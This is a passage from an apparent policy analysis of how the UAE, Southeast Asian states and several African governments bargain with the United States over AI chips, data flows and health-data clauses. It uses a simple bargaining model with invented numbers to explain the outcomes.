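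The memo warns that leverage may be a "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before suppliers diversify. In the invented example, a host that cuts off a supplier gives that supplier a reason to find another site. If the supplier's no-deal payoff then rises from 40 to 60, the host's share in the next round falls from 40 to 30. A government keeps its leverage if it can deter others from cutting it off without retaliating. The memo suggests that sovereign capacity may increasingly serve as this kind of deterrent.

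Leverage also shifts after an investment is made. Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how foreign mining and oil companies lost bargaining power after they had invested, because the host could raise taxes and the companies couldn't move their mines and wells. Data centres fit this pattern only partly. Their owners want new chips every few years, so the supplier regains leverage with each upgrade. In Abu Dhabi, the host has also paid for much of the construction, which leaves G42 with buildings that are worth little without American chips and tenants. Chatham House advises states to use their energy, location and market access "at the point of alignment", when they choose a superpower to work with. That is probably right for a state in the UAE's position, which has less to offer after it has spent the money.

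### The UAE's chips

The UAE wanted a much larger number of advanced chips than other states in the three regions could expect. Its May 2025 agreement with the United States would reportedly let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In return, it promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, to bring its security rules closer to American ones, and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. It had already announced that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

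Approval came slowly. The 35,000 chips that Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025 were 7 per cent of the reported annual figure.

Since 10 July 2026, the UAE government and approved companies have been able to buy advanced computing equipment without licences, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies include G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. BIS moved the UAE from two country groups that face tighter controls into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). The change also covers satellites, spacecraft, some military equipment, and technology for desalination and civil nuclear power, and it lifted restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes.

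The breadth of that list is the best evidence that hosting data centres was not the main reason Washington agreed, since a concession won that way would probably have stopped at chips. The Commerce Department cited the two countries' long military partnership, the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion, and their cooperation on AI. Freifeld also points to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The timing fits that explanation, because the decision came a little over four months after the war with Iran began, while the promise of hosting American companies had produced limited approvals for more than a year.

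American commercial interest also played a part. Varghese lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Amazon, Apple, Meta and xAI among the companies that can now bring chips into the UAE without individual licences, so much of the benefit goes to American business. But commercial interest doesn't explain why the UAE did better than its neighbours. Saudi Arabia has cheap energy, big American customers and an investment pledge approaching $1 trillion, but exporters still need licences to ship chips there. Military value alone doesn't explain it either, since Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region and has no such exemption. The UAE's combination of military help, investment and early promises about China seems to have mattered more than any single factor.

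The UAE had plenty of leverage as an ally that Washington needed in a war, but these explanations show that its leverage came from sources other than a demand for AI sovereignty. It gave up some freedom of choice to get the chips, by promising to cut its AI ties with China. The terms it accepted were about who could obtain American technology, and no published condition required it to test frontier models or report dangerous capabilities.

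### The trade agreements of Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia and Indonesia bargained under a threat of tariffs. Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States had threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods and settled for 19 per cent, with some products exempt. Malaysia promised to let businesses transfer data abroad with appropriate protections, and to consult the United States before signing digital trade agreements that would harm essential American interests. It also agreed to align with unilateral American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them.

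Indonesia obtained the same 19 per cent tariff, down from a threatened 32. In a framework announced in July 2025, it agreed to recognise the United States as adequately protecting personal data, cooperate on export controls, and lift restrictions on selling critical minerals to American buyers. The promise on data was awkward to carry out because Indonesia had not yet set up an authority to supervise transfers. The two countries signed a full agreement in February 2026.

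Within days, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. Neither agreement was in force then, and it is unclear whether either has taken effect since. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's reference to "existing agreements" on 1 December suggests that Malaysia still considers itself bound by some commitments. In Nash's model, the ruling improved both countries' no-deal payoffs, but only after they had settled their terms. The improvement was also limited, because American presidents can impose tariffs under other laws.

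Data sovereignty rules gave these governments something to trade. For example, they can relax a localisation law that American companies dislike in exchange for lower tariffs. Malaysia's promise on export controls went further than anything Singapore has accepted.

These concessions brought little protection on chips. A year after Malaysia signed, BIS put both countries on its list of places with a high risk of diversion. Promising to follow American controls evidently could not replace evidence that chips stayed where they were supposed to be, or the other things the UAE had to offer. Like the UAE's, the known commitments covered trade and diversion, and none dealt with what a frontier model can do.

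### Health money for health data

African states have bargained over data most directly in health agreements. After the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025, it began to negotiate health funding country by country under its America First Global Health Strategy. Since December 2025 it has signed memorandums worth $20 billion with more than 30 countries, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026). Recipient governments promise to pay a growing share themselves.

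At least nine African states have also signed agreements to share data and biological specimens with the United States (Zimba 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*). The states must send both within five days of an American request. The US government may pass the material to as many as ten unnamed non-governmental American organisations, which may use it to develop tests and treatments. The country that supplied the material has no guarantee of benefiting, because it would have to pay for treatments and would receive them only if funds were available and American domestic needs had been met.

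**Zambia** had the most to lose by refusing. The United States funded 84 per cent of its HIV programme in 2024, and 1.3 million Zambians take antiretroviral medicine, according to *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (Cullinan, 2026). The United States also wanted better access to Zambia's copper, lithium and cobalt. Cullinan cites a leaked State Department memo, first reported by the New York Times, that recommended being willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". This corresponds to the last row of the table of invented numbers, in which the supplier makes failure more painful for the host.

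Zambia held out for ten months before signing a health financing agreement with the United States on 8 October 2026. The clauses on patient data and specimens had been dropped. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the United States will provide $1.52 billion and Zambia $975 million over five years. Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, judges that Zambia got better terms than its neighbours.

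Zambia's health minister said that no draft he saw had mentioned minerals, while its foreign minister said that the health and minerals agreements had needed "decoupling". Both could be right if the link existed only in the wider negotiations. The minerals agreement is still under discussion, so Washington may yet use it to recover some of what it gave up on health.

Zimbabwe declined a $365 million American offer, partly because of the data and specimen terms. Its government's spokesman complained that the country would supply raw material for research with no assurance that Zimbabweans could get the resulting treatments. The American embassy disputes part of the government's account, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). Zimbabwe kept control of its data, but American funding for health programmes, which had helped more than 95 per cent of its people with HIV to get treatment, stopped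 at the end of September. The ambassador, Pamela Tremont, called the refusal a "sovereign decision" and said that relations would now centre on commerce, including mining and AI, according to ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026).

**Ghana** had much less at stake. The American offer was worth $109 million and required 25 years of citizens' health records. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's data protection regulator, said the terms also covered dashboards, data models and other parts of the system, and would have let ten American entities use them without Ghana's prior approval. His remarks come from a report by You and colleagues for China's state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look unwelcome, but he spoke on the record and the details match the published agreements elsewhere.

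President John Mahama rejected the offer and later defended the decision, calling the terms humiliating (Graphic Online, *US, Ghana health pact humiliating*). Mahama said that by 10 October the Americans had come back to change or remove the clauses Ghana disliked (*US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement*, 2026). Ten days later the government was examining a revised proposal, and the health minister insisted in an interview that he was under no pressure to accept it (*Gov't reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection*, 2026).

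Six members of Ghana's parliament have since introduced a bill that would forbid transfers of sensitive health data abroad without parliament's approval, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026). Such a law could help Ghana's negotiators as well as its patients. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength from being unable to concede, because the other side knows that pressing for more will achieve nothing. A Ghanaian minister who could not legally agree to share the data would find it easier to refuse.

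On 4 December 2025, **Kenya** signed a health funding framework under which the United States would contribute $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million, along with a separate data-sharing agreement. Campaigners and a senator, Okiya Omtatah, then challenged the deals in court. The Consumer Federation of Kenya argued that once the data had gone abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall it or oversee its use, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026).

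The High Court suspended the framework on 19 December 2025, and the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026. The appeal court's reasons show how far dependence can limit a court as well as a government. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that stopping the programme could cost the lives of people with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, and gave this danger more weight than the risks of going ahead. They also noted that no court had yet found the framework unconstitutional.

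On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both agreements void with immediate effect. Her main ground was that the government had not given the public a meaningful say, according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) by KELIN, a Kenyan health-rights group. The Attorney General and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked her to suspend the ruling for 30 days, and she refused. The Office, which wrote Kenya's rules on sending data abroad, was thus seeking more time for an agreement to send data abroad. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that the government wanted the month for diplomatic and legislative consultations.

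If the lack of public participation was the only flaw, the government could consult Kenyans and sign the same text again. It could also appeal, although the Court of Appeal can no longer say that no judge has ruled against the framework. Or it could return to Washington and ask for Zambia's terms, citing the court judgment. Kenya's dependence on the money will weaken its position in any talks.

### Did refusing work?

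Two of the four African states got better terms or a new offer by refusing. The size of the offers explains only part of this pattern. Spread over five years, the American offers came to roughly $14 per person a year in Zambia, $6 in Kenya, $4 in Zimbabwe and 60 cents in Ghana. Ghana had little to lose, so its refusal fits Nash's rule. But Zambia, the most dependent of the four, still got the data clauses removed.

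Minerals alone don't seem to explain Zambia's success. Washington also wanted an agreement on copper, but Zimbabwe lost its health funding despite having some of Africa's largest lithium deposits. It probably also mattered that Zambia stayed in the talks while Zimbabwe declined the agreement altogether. The leak may have helped Zambia too, by making the threat embarrassing. Cullinan reports that the chief science officer of the American HIV programme resigned in protest at Zambia's treatment.

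Another possibility is that Washington didn't value the clauses very highly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deal without the data clauses is worth 100 to the two countries combined. The clauses raise the United States' payoff by 10 and lower Zambia's by 50, so a deal that includes them is worth only 60. That equals the sum of the two no-deal payoffs (20 and 40), so there is no joint gain and no reason to sign. Dropping the clauses restores a deal that benefits both sides. On this explanation, Zambia had to persuade the Americans that it strongly objected to the clauses, and ten months of delay was a convincing way to do so.

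| State | What Washington wanted | What the state obtained | What it conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No diversion to China; investment | Chips without licences | AI ties with China; investment pledges |
| Malaysia | Freer data flows; export-control alignment | 19 per cent tariff, not 25 | Both, if the agreement takes effect |
| Indonesia | The same, plus minerals | 19 per cent tariff, not 32 | Data transfers, export-control cooperation and mineral exports, if it takes effect |
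| Zambia | Health data, specimens, minerals | $1.52 billion without data clauses | $975 million of its own spending; minerals talks continue |
| Zimbabwe | Health data, specimens | Control of its data | American health funding |
| Ghana | 25 years of health records | A revised offer | Nothing so far |
| Kenya | Health data, specimens | $1.6 billion, now in doubt | Data sharing, until the court annulled it |

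Ghana and Zambia could bargain over data because nobody else can supply Ghanaian or Zambian health records. A site for a data centre is easier to replace. If Malaysia set conditions that Nvidia or an American cloud company disliked, the chips could go elsewhere, since demand for them is strong in many countries. This suggests that states will usually gain more leverage by withholding national data than by withholding land and electricity.

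The advantage does not extend to frontier AI, because developers do not need a ministry's patient files. Kenya could refuse to share its health records and still have no influence over a model's price, its safeguards or the risk of another suspension.

### Bargaining together

States can worsen a supplier's alternatives by refusing a deal together. Suppose three hosts face the same supplier, with the invented payoffs used earlier. If they negotiate separately, each receives 40, because the supplier can sell to the other two if one refuses. If they negotiate as a group, the supplier's no-deal payoff with each might fall to 10, and each host would then receive 20 + ½ × (100 − 20 − 10) = 55.

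The supplier then has a strong reason to split them. When the three hosts negotiate together, it keeps 45 from each, or 135 in total. If it offers one host 65 to sign alone, it keeps 35 from that deal and can go back to taking 60 from each of the others, for a total of 155. The supplier and the defector both gain, while the other two hosts fall back to 40 each. Such a group therefore needs a way to punish members who break their promise to refuse together.

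Stanford FSI sees the same problem in proposals for a "third stack", AI systems independent of both superpowers and built on open models and varied hardware. Washington could see the stack as a national security threat and try to prevent it by offering members separate deals. The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" shows that some officials have considered a blunter approach. Brookings expects that even a cautious coalition could face licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter end-use terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, or tariffs on semiconductors.

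Brookings still recommends pooling government purchases. Under its plan, Europe, Japan and South Korea would make binding promises to buy one another's systems for services such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where the operator's legal home matters more than price. These purchases would give suppliers steady customers and data to improve their products. But the plan relies on assets such as chip-making machinery and memory chips, which the American industry needs and which the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa mostly lack.

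The most ambitious proposal is for these states to build a frontier model together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the high fixed cost of training and then run their own copies at home. Federated learning could train the joint model on each country's data without moving that data across borders, which would suit states with strict localisation laws. The post also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

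Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks such projects will fail. The most ambitious aim to match the computing capacity that American companies had a year earlier, and that capacity keeps growing. A promising national model may also discourage a government from negotiating for better foreign ones until it is too late. Delays in Europe support Leicht's doubts about these projects. According to the OECD guest post, Europe would have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027, but Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026. Much of the computing power that the post relies on is European, so an African or Southeast Asian member would probably join as a junior partner.

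Pooling looks more useful where members have something scarce. The nine or more African states that accepted the American data terms could now ask together for Zambia's version. They could also write a most-favoured-nation clause into future agreements, which would automatically give each state any better term that Washington later gave another. This would pool some of their leverage without a joint negotiation, and no member would gain by leaving the group early. Washington would have reason to resist the clause, since any concession it made to one country would then apply to all the others.

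Southeast Asian states have a harder task with chips. Four members of ASEAN are on the November 2026 list, but they want different things. Singapore is negotiating "trusted access" for its own users, while Malaysia also wants to keep its Chinese investors. A joint position would probably have to be narrow, such as asking BIS to decide licence applications within a fixed time or accept a common standard for customer checks. All four could support that, because each has local companies waiting for chips while American competitors do not need licences.

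### Access in exchange for safety

Stanford FSI suggests a bargain in which the United States offers assured access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. Even a country that can run most of its services on weaker open models may want the best systems for a few purposes, such as finding flaws in its electricity grid before an attacker does. Washington might put that country's cyber-defence team on a permanent list of approved users, much as it listed approved organisations when it eased the block on Mythos 5 in June 2026. In return, the country might require its data centres to identify the ultimate owners of large customers, or it might share test results with the network of AI safety institutes.

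Such a list would address the most serious of three risks that Leicht identifies for countries that import AI. A supplier may raise its prices, which a buyer can limit by staying able to switch suppliers. It may reduce supply when computing power is scarce, so it helps to buy from data centres in several countries. Or it may cut the buyer off. Leicht recommends economy-wide agreements between governments and developers, backed by secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive uses and a weaker allied model to fall back on.

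Lack of trust is the main obstacle to assured access. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporter's reputation and business for a long time. The prospect of that damage did not prevent the June suspension, perhaps because officials saw it as a safety measure rather than an attack on customers. The suspension made promises from the same government less credible. Suppose a host values guaranteed access at 50 but sees only a 60 per cent chance that the guarantee will hold. With these invented numbers, the offer is worth 30, so the host would reject it for an alternative worth 40. The memo concludes that, without trust, assurances come second to mutual leverage.

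According to the memo, the exchange also probably would not work for states that have nothing Washington wants. Its examples of what a partner might offer are India's data and Brazil's energy. This objection is strong for a country like Rwanda, which has few chips and little spare power. It is weaker for a host like Malaysia, because Washington would value the safety commitments, especially an enforceable duty to identify who rents chips in Johor. Kenya's Swahili testers are also valuable to Washington, though less so.

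Many governments worry more about lost jobs than about catastrophic AI risk. A state can still accept a condition it cares little about if it gets enough in return. The UAE, for example, accepted American terms about China without any sign that it shared Washington's fears. But a government that promises safety checks only to get chips will have little reason to enforce them once the chips arrive. Commitments that also serve the host country are more likely to last. For example, a rule that operators must report AI-assisted cyberattacks would protect Kenyan banks as well as American ones.

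Singapore's October memorandum with Anthropic comes closest to the proposal, but it does not bind Washington. By contrast, the UAE's July terms gave Abu Dhabi chips without licences and without any published condition on frontier safety. Washington can still offer the UAE early access to new models, but it has already granted the relief from chip licences that the UAE wanted most.
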